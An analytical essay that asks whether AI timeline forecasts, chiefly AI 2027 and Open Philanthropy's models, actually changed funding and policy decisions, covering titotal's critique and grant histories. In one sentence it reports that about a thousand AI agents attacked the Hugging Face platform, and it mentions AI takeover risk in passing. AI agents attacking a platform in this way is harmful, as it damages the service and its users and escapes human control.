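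Kokotajlo still has access to politicians. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that he guessed there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. He asked for more transparency and for companies to redirect computing power away from that goal. Much of his argument was about the recent attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by about a thousand AI agents. If Congress did what he asked, it would be very hard to tell how much the forecast had influenced the decision and how much the attack had.

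The traces are a little clearer among individuals and funders. The AI Futures Project (2025) reported on its fundraising page that it had run about 35 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company. Two people said that an exercise had caused them to shift their career path. This looks like instrumental use of the exercise, though not necessarily of the timelines model. It is not known what the two would have done otherwise, or whether a later forecast would have led them to switch back.

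The same page contains a good example of conceptual use. Neel Nanda, who recommends grants through the funding site Manifund, made what he called a token donation. He wrote that the scenario was substantially faster than he predicted, but that it had made his thinking more concrete and alerted him to considerations such as whether an AI would try to align its successor. He learned something from *AI 2027* without accepting its dates. Conceptual use is rarely easier to see than this, and we know about this case only because he described it.

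Larger donors also gave to the AI Futures Project, which received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors in 2025. These gifts show that people valued the group's work, but not whether they valued it because they thought it accurate or because it had reached so many readers.

*ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) announced one other grant with a stated reason, $30,000 for Bengusu Ozcan's team at the Centre for Future Generations, which produces similar scenarios in Europe and explains them to EU policy-makers. It said the funders "were encouraged by the reception of the AI 2027 scenario in the United States." Scott Alexander, who runs the grants programme, also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

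*AI 2027* influenced this funding decision, but the stated reason has nothing to do with the output of its timelines model. The same reason would apply if the scenario had put the same events in 2032 and been just as popular. The grant also didn't go against the producer's interest, since it paid for more work of the kind that Alexander had helped to create. It may still have been a sensible grant, because the popularity of one scenario is relevant evidence about whether policy-makers will pay attention to another. But the funders learned from the persuasive value of *AI 2027*, so their decision can't be used as evidence that its forecast was informative.

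### titotal's critique of the timelines model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) examined the calculation itself. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, was at first content to wait for the predictions to fail, but decided to read the code when the scenario kept spreading.

The model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its simpler version extended the trend in METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate. The modellers gave about 40% of the probability to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The total time for all future doublings is then:

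4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve goes through infinitely many doublings in 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula.

It has surprisingly little effect on the earlier part of the curve as well. One of the two main forecasters thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, or roughly 250 working hours. That is ten doublings from 15 minutes, which take 45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 29 months. Now suppose that AI in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds. It would need about 36 more doublings, but they would add only 15 months. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, they would add more than 13 years. (These figures leave out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.)

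A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the actual simulation. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The model as a whole did depend on its starting point, because some of the simulations followed other curves.

This flaw matters because a model can only inform people about evidence that changes its output, and the output of the superexponential part hardly changed with how capable AI was in 2025. It did change with the first doubling time, since doubling that would double the 45 months. It also depended heavily on the 10%, which the modellers had picked without much explanation and originally treated as certain. Lifland had already added uncertainty about the 10% in an update shortly before the critique.

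titotal's other main finding concerned a graph that the group had published to show the forecast. The simulation had not produced it. The caption put each doubling at 15% easier instead of 10%, and the graph left out the two earliest data points, which fitted the curve less well. Alexander had described a version of it as *AI 2027*'s prediction, and Kokotajlo had pointed out that a new AI model's result was consistent with it. After titotal's questions, Lifland compared the graph with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it wasn't representative. Anyone who had watched new results land on the line and trusted the model more as a result had been persuaded by something that was no evidence about the model.

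The modellers preferred a more complicated version, which added a benchmark of research engineering tasks and several further gaps for AI to cross. titotal found that the simulation code did not include the curve they had fitted to the benchmark scores. It used the forecasters' own estimates, which Lifland said the curve had "informed". titotal first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word and apologised after finding that a table in the write-up listed the estimates. titotal still thought the presentation was misleading.

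To show how little the data constrained forecasts, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's results, which then consisted of 11 data points. The curves, none of which titotal endorsed, implied that a superhuman coder was anywhere from less than a year away to never coming.

At the end of the critique, titotal objects most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them," and reports having seen this happen with *AI 2027*. The critique gives no names or numbers, but examples in online discussion included moving into AI safety work, saving more, and putting off a PhD, a house purchase or children. titotal advised people to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if their view of AI was mistaken.

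If the complaint is accurate, *AI 2027* did have instrumental use. The critique also gives strong reason to think that some of that use depended on the model appearing more rigorous than it was. It doesn't show that the people involved chose badly, because a flawed forecast can still fall on the correct side of someone's break-even point, and titotal doesn't compare their choices with what they would have done without the forecast.

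### "Least bad", and the choice to do nothing

Lifland replied beneath titotal's post, speaking for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several of the mistakes, promised to correct them and awarded titotal $500, but they maintained their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The two versions of the updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a probability of roughly 25–40% for superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

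More broadly, he defended their model as the "least bad" timelines model available. He thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgment than to leave it out for lack of data, and he valued publishing the reasoning so that others could criticise it and build on it. The critique is decent evidence for that last point, since titotal could find the errors only because the code was public.

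Ben West, another commenter, asked titotal which less shoddy model people should base life decisions on, if not this one. West argued that intuition is just another kind of model and doesn't deserve special trust. Someone who keeps the same job, savings and family plans is acting as if AI won't disrupt them soon, which could also be wrong, so by this argument inaction needs as much justification as action.

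West is right about that, but it doesn't follow that a poor formal model is better than none. The commenter JWS cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet Union would overtake the US in national output as an example of a model that was worse than nothing. JWS also mentioned *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe in the 2010s. It became much less convincing after critics corrected a spreadsheet error that had left several countries out of an average. The fourth sign in the table fits this case, because the error gave a government reason to reconsider its budget only if it had relied on the calculation, rather than wanting austerity anyway.

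Gregory Lewis thought that West had overlooked titotal's actual advice. People who want to use models could consult a wide range of them, including some in which progress stalls, and give this one very little weight, or they could look for robust plans, as titotal suggested. Lifland largely agreed about robust plans but doubted that anyone could find them without at least a vague idea of how likely various outcomes were. He also noted that titotal had not given a probability for artificial general intelligence by 2030, and that this probability would matter for many choices.

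Robust plans can replace forecasts for some policy options but not others. The Centre for Future Generations, which received the $30,000 grant, later tested more than forty policy options for Europe against five AI scenarios, from slow progress to an intelligence explosion. It published the twenty that performed well in all five. A government could adopt those twenty without predicting when transformative AI will arrive. To decide on options that did well in some scenarios and badly in others, it would need to know which scenario was more likely.

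The same is true of the life decisions. titotal calculated that simply extending METR's long-run trend would give a superhuman coder in 2031 or 2035, depending on which forecaster's threshold you use. If someone in 2025 is deciding whether to start a five-year PhD, superhuman coders would arrive well before they finish in the *AI 2027* scenario, but after they finish on METR's trend. The choice of model could easily change their decision, so titotal's criticisms matter a lot to them. Someone choosing a field for a forty-year career would face superhuman coders early on in either case, so they could reject the *AI 2027* model completely and still have good reason to go into AI safety.

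So the "least bad" defence helps only where the choice of model would change the decision, and there it needs more support than Lifland gave it. The model should be compared with whatever the person would otherwise have used, which for many people might have been METR's simple trend or a rough guess. A model can be the best published attempt to include every important factor and still be a worse guide than one of those. West shows that people who ignored *AI 2027* were also making a bet, but not that following it would have been a better one.

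The critique also made it possible to look for the fourth sign. The model's producers agreed to correct the graph and drop one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and the AI Futures Project released a substantially new model on 31 December 2025, so they evidently cared whether the calculation was right. Less is known about the users. Everyone who had changed a career, a savings plan or a grant because of the timelines model had a reason to reconsider that decision in June 2025, but neither titotal nor Lifland reports that anyone did. The European grant came later that year, when the model's flaws were already public, and those flaws had no bearing on the reason the funders gave for it.

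## Did Open Philanthropy's models change what it funded?

Open Philanthropy is the most likely place to find a grant that a forecasting model changed, because Cotra and Carlsmith worked in the same organisation as the people who chose the grants. *AI 2027* had to reach decision-makers from outside. If Cotra's and Carlsmith's models had no visible effect at Open Philanthropy, a large effect at a funder that had only read about them would be surprising.

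### AI was a priority before the models

Open Philanthropy made AI a high priority four years before Cotra wrote her biological anchors report. Holden Karnofsky, then its chief executive, explained why in a 2016 post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He believed there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area without this belief, but that the belief was important for giving it as high a priority as he planned. A commenter quotes this passage in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an online debate from December 2025.

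This is a clear written link between a forecast and a funding priority, but the forecast seems to have come largely from judgment and conversation. An extract in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* names the technical advisers Karnofsky had spoken to most: Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends and relatively junior researchers, and acknowledged the risk of relying too heavily on the views of such an unrepresentative group.

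Karnofsky's public estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2036, which he had tied to the priority of AI, was the same before and after Cotra's model. In November 2021, the year after her report, he again put it at "at least 10%". He also gave about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, which was somewhat later than her model. His private estimate may have moved more than this suggests, since "at least 10%" covers a wide range and he said he could sympathise with someone who thought 40% or 50%.

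The model may still have been worth the money, because when Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for the report, nobody knew what she would find. If she had found a 1% chance by 2036 and Karnofsky had believed her, his 2016 reasoning implies that he would have given AI a lower priority. We can't know whether he would have accepted such an answer, because the report didn't give him one.

The model could also have changed decisions within the AI programme, since its output was fairly close to the threshold Cotra had described for choosing between narrower bets and slower work. But Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a plan for what it would have funded on either side of that threshold, or a list of any grants it reconsidered after reading her report.

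Open Philanthropy's decision process makes any effect of its models on grants hard to trace. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky explained that the funder had deliberately designed this process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. A model would therefore usually have to change someone's general outlook before it changed a grant, and that change might not be recorded. Staff did often record forecasts about grants, such as 70% confidence that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year (Prieto, 2022). These forecasts help staff learn what grantees achieve, but they don't show what staff would have funded without Cotra's model.

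### Did long timelines control the money?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the models influenced funding for the worse. His *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long, that its risk estimates were too low, and that these beliefs controlled its funding. His examples were Cotra's median timeline, which was about 30 years when she wrote, and Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate. He accused Carlsmith of the "multiple stage fallacy", which means dividing an event into so many steps that multiplying their probabilities gives too low a total.

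He asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing either that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, or that the funder had put its reputation behind such views. He would not accept evidence that staff were free to disagree.

Yudkowsky's main evidence about grants is his memory of Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the funder's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. If he is right, the funder used both models in its decisions, and they may have steered money away from a group that took the danger more seriously. But he doesn't name the staff or any grant they refused as a result. MIRI also wanted the funder's money, and he describes himself as an outsider who had largely stopped engaging with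 Open Philanthropy because he considered it a lost cause.

Concern about its reputation may also explain how Open Philanthropy treated MIRI. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in a grant report that it could have given MIRI anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. If reputation was the reason, better timelines wouldn't have brought MIRI more money.

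The most direct reply came from a commenter called Buck, presumably Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group that now receives large grants from the same funder. He wrote that many staff put extra effort into worlds with short timelines and high risk because they thought those worlds were easier to influence. He thought most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines under 30 years and a risk above 10%. He argued that the funder's AI safety grants would have been completely different if it had chosen them to suit longer timelines and lower risk. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as evidence on timelines but acknowledged that he had offered none on risk.

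A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, partly agreed with both men. The researcher thought Yudkowsky had fairly described the organisation's beliefs in 2020 as a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10%. But they didn't think those beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research, for the same reason Buck gave. They didn't know whether the beliefs had affected grants for communications, where Yudkowsky's complaint might be stronger.

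The S and L example shows how this defence could work. Suppose safety work could achieve so much more in the early scenario that a funder who failed to prepare for it would lose 36 units instead of 7. The break-even probability would then fall from 36% to 4/(4 + 36), or 10%, and the funder would choose S whether a model's output was 15% or 50%.

The defence also makes it harder to credit the models. If staff would have aimed their technical grants at short timelines whatever the median was, Cotra's median can't have made those grants better or worse.

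Karnofsky seems to have joined the debate himself, since the writer of one reply had overseen the funder's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022. He now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031, so he accepts that his old timelines may have been bad, but he disagrees that this would show his decisions were bad. He wrote that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty of reason to act urgently, and that he had spent a lot of time asking what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He thinks following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted more alignment research and less policy work, and some wanted to spend as much as possible.

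That is a judgment by the person responsible for the decisions, so it needs independent support. It does fit the 2016 post, in which he had already treated a modest chance of early AI as enough. Karnofsky also wrote that he often looks for the least forecasting effort that still allows good decisions. A leader with that attitude may have little use for the detail that a long report adds to a rough estimate.

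### Memories and dated evidence

Participants give conflicting accounts of what the funder told its grantees. Yudkowsky remembers staff explaining which premises would govern MIRI's funding. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher remembers asking a staff member for an opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member didn't want grantees to overfit to the funder's beliefs. Both could be accurate, since staff members may have behaved differently. We can't tell from these accounts how often grantees knew the funder's timelines or changed their proposals to suit them.

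Yudkowsky suspects that Open Philanthropy's models did change what it funded. He argues that grantees know where their money comes from, and that a funder with mild views will attract research that agrees with it. As an example, he said that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter checked the tournament report that seemed to be his source and found that the figure was at least 5%.

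The same exchange produced better evidence against Yudkowsky. Cotra's 2020 report predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025, while in 2022 the superforecasters predicted that the largest run in 2024 would cost $35 million. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should have forecast faster progress. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might secretly have wanted forecasts even more cautious than its own, and pointed to the winners of its 2023 essay contest. He conceded, though, that the superforecasters might have been honestly wrong.

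A 2017 exercise recorded what some people around the funder believed before Cotra's report. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reported that he and seven colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The group's median was 2034, 16 years earlier than Cotra's later median of 2050, although she was forecasting a more demanding milestone. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalls that people close to the funder generally had shorter timelines than her report did.

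Ord's colleagues didn't decide Open Philanthropy's grants, so the exercise can't show what Open Philanthropy's staff thought. But if MacAskill is right about Ord's colleagues, a funder that adopted Cotra's median would have moved towards longer timelines. We might then expect it to have shifted money to slower projects after 2020. Neither Yudkowsky nor the people who replied to him identified a grant that shows such a shift.

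Open Philanthropy's published reports may also not accurately reflect what its advisers believed. One commenter recalls a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the funder. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously without discussing them openly, because they feared that others would decide AI was important to get involved in and ignore the danger. If staff based grants on private timelines, we could learn little about their reasons by comparing those grants with Cotra's published median.

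Similarly, Karnofsky, the most senior person involved, evidently didn't adopt the output of his own organisation's risk model. He wrote in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident that AI would or would not take over, meaning anyone whose probability was below 10% or above 90%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% was below that 10% threshold. Karnofsky confirmed in the 2025 debate that he had held this view for most of the period. Buck considered Carlsmith's paper silly at the time and thought that most staff working on these grants had higher estimates.

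Open Philanthropy also had more than one timelines model. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who worked on it reported that the basic argument had been in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. This counts against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy investigated short timelines only once they were respectable. It also means that in the year before ChatGPT, staff who wanted to follow a timelines model would have had to choose between Davidson's and Cotra's.

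In the debate, Cotra's model most clearly influenced Kokotajlo, who was outside Open Philanthropy. He said that he had gone through her spreadsheet, replaced the inputs with ones he thought more accurate and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't just admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had shifted his intuitions, although he found it hard to be sure. He regards his later work as building on hers, so Open Philanthropy may have influenced *AI 2027* by paying for a model whose median he rejected. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, also disagreed with parts of the funder's reports but valued being able to discuss the question in such detail.

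### From $168 million to over $1 billion

The funder has since expanded its AI work quickly and explained its reasons more fully. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

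The head of this work gives two main reasons for the urgency. The first is that many experts, including the head, now expect transformative AI sooner. The second is that a lot of new philanthropic money may be coming, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. The second reason would justify faster grants even if nobody's timelines had changed.

The head attributes their shorter timelines to rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI coding agents, revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and their daily use of AI. This list does not include a forecasting model. A model could still have had an indirect effect, because modellers are presumably among the experts who changed their minds. The AI Futures Project began using company revenue to date milestones at about the same time, but a funder can read a revenue figure without a modeller's help.

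The head also thinks that most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. This limits how much of the $1 billion can depend on a forecast, but timelines can still affect how large a grant should be and how quickly it should be made. The organisation has started making larger and quicker grants. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and it approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. In 2025 it also created a team, led by Claire Zabel, to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams hedge across different timelines.

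Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving said it would spend more across its whole portfolio in 2026, for reasons that concerned its donors rather than forecasts about AI. The available assets of Good Ventures, its largest funder, had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, Good Ventures wanted to give faster, and other donors were showing more interest.

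Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by over 50% in 2025. If the AI safety budget had grown by 50%, it would have gone from $168 million to $252 million, but it reached $351 million. By this rough calculation, general growth leaves at most about $99 million of the increase unexplained. Possible explanations include shorter timelines, a better supply of good projects, more staff to assess them, and donors who particularly wanted to fund AI safety.

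Coefficient Giving's spending hasn't consistently followed changes in the best-known published model. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, but Coefficient Giving announced its general increase in spending that same month. The project then moved its dates earlier during 2026. This is weak evidence, since Coefficient Giving never said that it used the model and an organisation can't rewrite its budget every few months. Still, the growth looks more like a response to AI progress and available money than to the project's forecasts.

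The stated reasons also call for some caution, because the post is partly an appeal for people to start new AI safety organisations, and urgency helps such an appeal. Good Ventures, the main donor, had also long preferred to spend faster, so shorter timelines were a reason to do what it already wanted.

### A "key crux" and a closed call for proposals

Luke Muehlhauser, who manages Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, gives timelines a larger role. In a short testimonial in Epoch AI's report on its 2025 work (Epoch AI, 2026), he called timelines "a key crux" for the funder's AI grantmaking strategy, meaning a question whose answer would change the strategy. He said the organisation was working on an updated timelines analysis to help answer that question, and that it often used Epoch's reports as a source of inputs for the analysis.

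This is the most direct statement that Coefficient Giving intends to use a timelines model for decisions. It doesn't necessarily contradict the head of the AI programme. Even if most of the work is worthwhile on any timeline, decisions about the rest of it, or about how fast to spend, could still depend on timelines. However, Muehlhauser described how the analysis was meant to be used and didn't report that it had changed any decisions. Neither the post on scaling up AI work nor the announcements on global health cite the updated analysis.

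Muehlhauser wrote the testimonial for Epoch, which was using the report to raise money, and he later helped recommend a $68 million renewal of its funding over three years. Cotra and Davidson both sat on Epoch's board. His statement may still be true despite these ties, and someone who relies on Epoch's data has a good reason to fund it. But the renewal mostly shows that the funder values the data, and most of the expansion it pays for is in benchmarks, data collection and economics.

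Coefficient Giving's AI teams made a more specific decision in spring 2026, when they closed a request for proposals (an open invitation to apply for grants) so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. They said they had shifted towards this work as their timelines shortened, because many important gaps remained and they hadn't received good applications to fill them. In this case the default is at least clear, since the funder would otherwise have kept the call open and continued to assess whatever arrived.

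Timelines were only part of the reason. The teams said they would rather have had enough staff to do both, so they might have kept the call if they had hired more people. They did not mention a model or say how short their timelines would have to be to justify the change. The decision could also turn out badly if the best ideas would have come from applicants the funder did not think to approach.

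### The $1 billion for GiveWell

Coefficient Giving's largest announcement of 2026 was about global health. On 23 July it raised its 2026 commitment to projects recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives expected future funding, from Good Ventures and others, as the most important reason. If more donors will soon support the same programmes, it makes sense to spend now, while saving a life costs less, and to help the programmes grow.

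The announcement describes rapid AI progress as "a secondary factor". It reasons that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that people need less aid. Money held back for global health would then do less good later, so a higher probability of transformative AI or an earlier date favours spending it sooner. This shows which way a forecast should move the budget, which few funders have published. There is no estimate of how much smaller the grant would have been without this factor.

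Two of the organisation's leaders, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, had different timelines but supported the same increase, so a model that settled their disagreement might not have changed the decision. A third reason for the increase was that the organisation now deferred more to Good Ventures' long-standing preference for faster spending.

The effects of expected funding and AI progress on spending may be hard to separate. Future funding depends on what Coefficient Giving calls "extremely volatile assets", which it does not name. If they include shares in AI companies, rapid AI progress would both increase the money available and shorten people's timelines. Spending would then rise as timelines shortened, even if nobody at the funder consulted a forecast.

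Six weeks later, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explained a wider expansion of the same programme. Its reasons were again the prospect of new donors and the time organisations need to grow. It did not mention AI timelines, which is consistent with their secondary role in July.

### How strong is each link?

The table shows a grade for each link between a forecast and a funding decision. "Documented" means the funder gave the forecast as a reason in writing, around the time of the decision. "Asserted" means someone well placed to know has claimed the link, but no document ties it to particular grants. "Absent" means neither kind of evidence connects the two.

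| Link | Source of the forecast | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance by 2036 → high priority for AI, 2016 | Karnofsky's judgment | Documented |
| Biological anchors → priority or size of the AI programme, 2020–22 | Cotra's model | Absent |
| Long timelines and low risk → MIRI's chances of funding | Cotra's and Carlsmith's models | Asserted by Yudkowsky, and disputed |
| Possible short timelines → choice of technical grants before ChatGPT | Staff judgment | Asserted by Buck and a former grantee, with some support from the 2016 post |
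| Shorter timelines → larger and faster AI grants, 2026 | AI progress, company revenue and personal use | Documented as one of two main reasons |
| Shorter timelines → closed request for proposals, 2026 | The teams' own timelines | Documented, alongside a shortage of staff |
| Transformative AI in the coming years → $1 billion for GiveWell | Leaders' differing timelines | Documented as a secondary reason |
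| Updated timelines analysis → AI grantmaking strategy | A new model | Asserted as an intention, but absent for any particular grant |

Every documented link starts from a belief held by someone at Open Philanthropy, and none of the documents says that a model produced that belief. Cotra's report may well have helped form some of these beliefs, since her colleagues are very unlikely to have ignored it. But they were also talking to AI researchers, using the technology and watching companies grow, and it would now be very hard to tell how much each influence contributed.

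The updated analysis offers a better chance to see whether modeling changes funding, because Muehlhauser announced its purpose before Coefficient Giving had published any result. If Coefficient Giving also published the grants it had planned beforehand and the ones it changed afterwards, outsiders could see whether the model had affected its funding. A result that lengthened the funder's timelines would be especially informative, because the funder would then have to decide whether to slow down.

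## What do other organisations say the forecasts changed?

Forecasting groups outside Coefficient Giving also say that their work has changed decisions. Their best-documented example is a Coefficient Giving grant programme that paid researchers to build better benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to test AI systems. Cotra (2023) announced the programme in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says that one of the institute's tournaments partly inspired the programme.

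### A tournament and a call for harder benchmarks

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in the risks under discussion, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first submitted their own forecasts, then discussed them in online groups and could revise them. The results therefore summarise what people believed after discussion, not the output of a simulation.

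The chief executive highlights two findings. Participants expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, meaning that the best AI systems would score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Disagreements about benchmark scores also did not explain participants' disagreements about AI's effects on the world. According to the chief executive, the call for proposals cites the tournament, and someone told the institute that these findings had played a role in the call.

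In one note, Open Philanthropy wrote that participants broadly agreed about how fast benchmark scores would rise. In another, it wrote that sceptical and worried experts had made the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU, two well-known tests of mathematics and academic knowledge. It argued separately against easy benchmarks. Most existing tests of AI agents used games or simple web searches, it said, and if the next generation of agents did these perfectly, it might still not be obvious how close they were to doing work that mattered.

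The agreement between sceptics and worriers is a good reason to want different benchmarks. Suppose both groups give AI an 80% chance of reaching some score on MATH by 2025. When it does, both are equally unsurprised, so neither has a reason to move towards the other's view. A benchmark can only help to settle the argument if the two groups predict different results. Open Philanthropy hoped to fund tests hard and realistic enough that a high score would worry a sceptic and a low one would reassure a worrier.

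The funder could learn something from the tournament even if the forecasts were inaccurate. If everyone in the tournament had been far too cautious about MATH, their agreement would still have shown that MATH couldn't settle their dispute. This makes the tournament a fairly clear case of conceptual use, but much weaker evidence that funders make better grants when they act on forecasts.

It is also hard to say how much the tournament contributed. Cotra, who led the programme, told 80,000 Hours that she had been dissatisfied with technical grants that rested on a researcher's reputation and interest in safety. She wanted to make some grants whose purpose she could defend in detail, and her main attempt was to fund agent benchmarks. The slides for a webinar about the programme, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, give wide disagreement over large language models (LLMs) and regulators'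 reliance on tests of AI capabilities as its motivation, and don't mention the tournament. But Ezra Karger, a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, commented on a draft of the call, so the institute could influence it directly. The tournament was probably one of several reasons for the programme, and Cotra might well have funded benchmarks without it.

The call led to $25 million in grants. Cotra acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that a sceptic could say she should have put in much less effort and funded twice as much work across ten different areas. This gives some idea of what she could have done instead, but she described it afterwards, and it was not a plan she had written down and then dropped because of the tournament.

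Before the launch, Cotra worried that better benchmarks might speed up AI development, so in September 2023 she sent a survey to 47 senior people who worked on AI risk. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive and one leaned negative. However, the main question asked them to ignore opportunity cost, meaning what else the same time and money could have achieved. Their answers therefore compared the call with doing nothing, while decision value requires a comparison with the default decision. Kokotajlo raised opportunity cost anyway, saying he favoured the call but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

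Governments were using benchmarks funded by the grants within about a year of the programme's launch. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers cybersecurity, to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But one of the Anthropic models already equalled or beat human performance in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so part of the new benchmark was approaching saturation, as the old ones had. The funder also still described experts as disagreeing significantly about what language models would be able to do, so if the benchmarks had brought sceptics and worriers closer together, the effect was too small for the funder to notice.

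### Decisions that the institute cannot describe

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says it has also informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which are a company's own rules about the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The institute says it has advised senior US national security officials and completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants. The chief executive says most of the details must stay private.

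The public knows what kind of choice each client faced, but not which option it chose or what it would otherwise have done. The national security example is slightly more specific. The institute runs ForecastBench, which measures how well AI systems forecast, and its results suggested that AI might catch up with the best human forecasters in roughly a year if the trend continued. This interested senior officials, and the chief executive counts it as a case of important people paying attention to forecasts and using them. It is easy to believe that they paid attention, but nobody has described an official doing anything differently as a result, such as changing a budget or an intelligence programme.

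Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation, since few companies would want outsiders to read drafts of their safety rules. The institute says it mostly shares its case studies with its funders and has them assess the work's value. This is a real check, because a funder with the details could ask a company what its policy looked like before the forecasts arrived. But the public has to trust both the institute and organisations that have already chosen to pay for its work. The funders might also struggle to tell what a company would have done without the advice, and critics of forecasting doubt that the companies would have behaved any differently.

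Even a confirmed change could have been for the worse, for example if a forecast of low risk led a company to drop a safeguard it needed.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

A public study illustrates what the institute can offer these clients. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk for 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The participants then estimated the risk again, assuming that AI had gained certain abilities or that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

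The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these median answers from the experts:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
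| The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies keep their models' weights private and make the models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

These forecasts are much more useful for making a decision than a predicted date for transformative AI, because they estimate the risk with and without a policy. If the forecasts are right, the safeguards cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying that by 100,000 deaths gives at least 850 expected deaths avoided per year. The safeguards are worth having if the epidemic would do more than about 118 times as much harm as a year of the safeguards costs (1 ÷ 0.0085). A government could make this comparison using its own estimates of cost and harm, and two governments that disagreed could see where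 their estimates differed.

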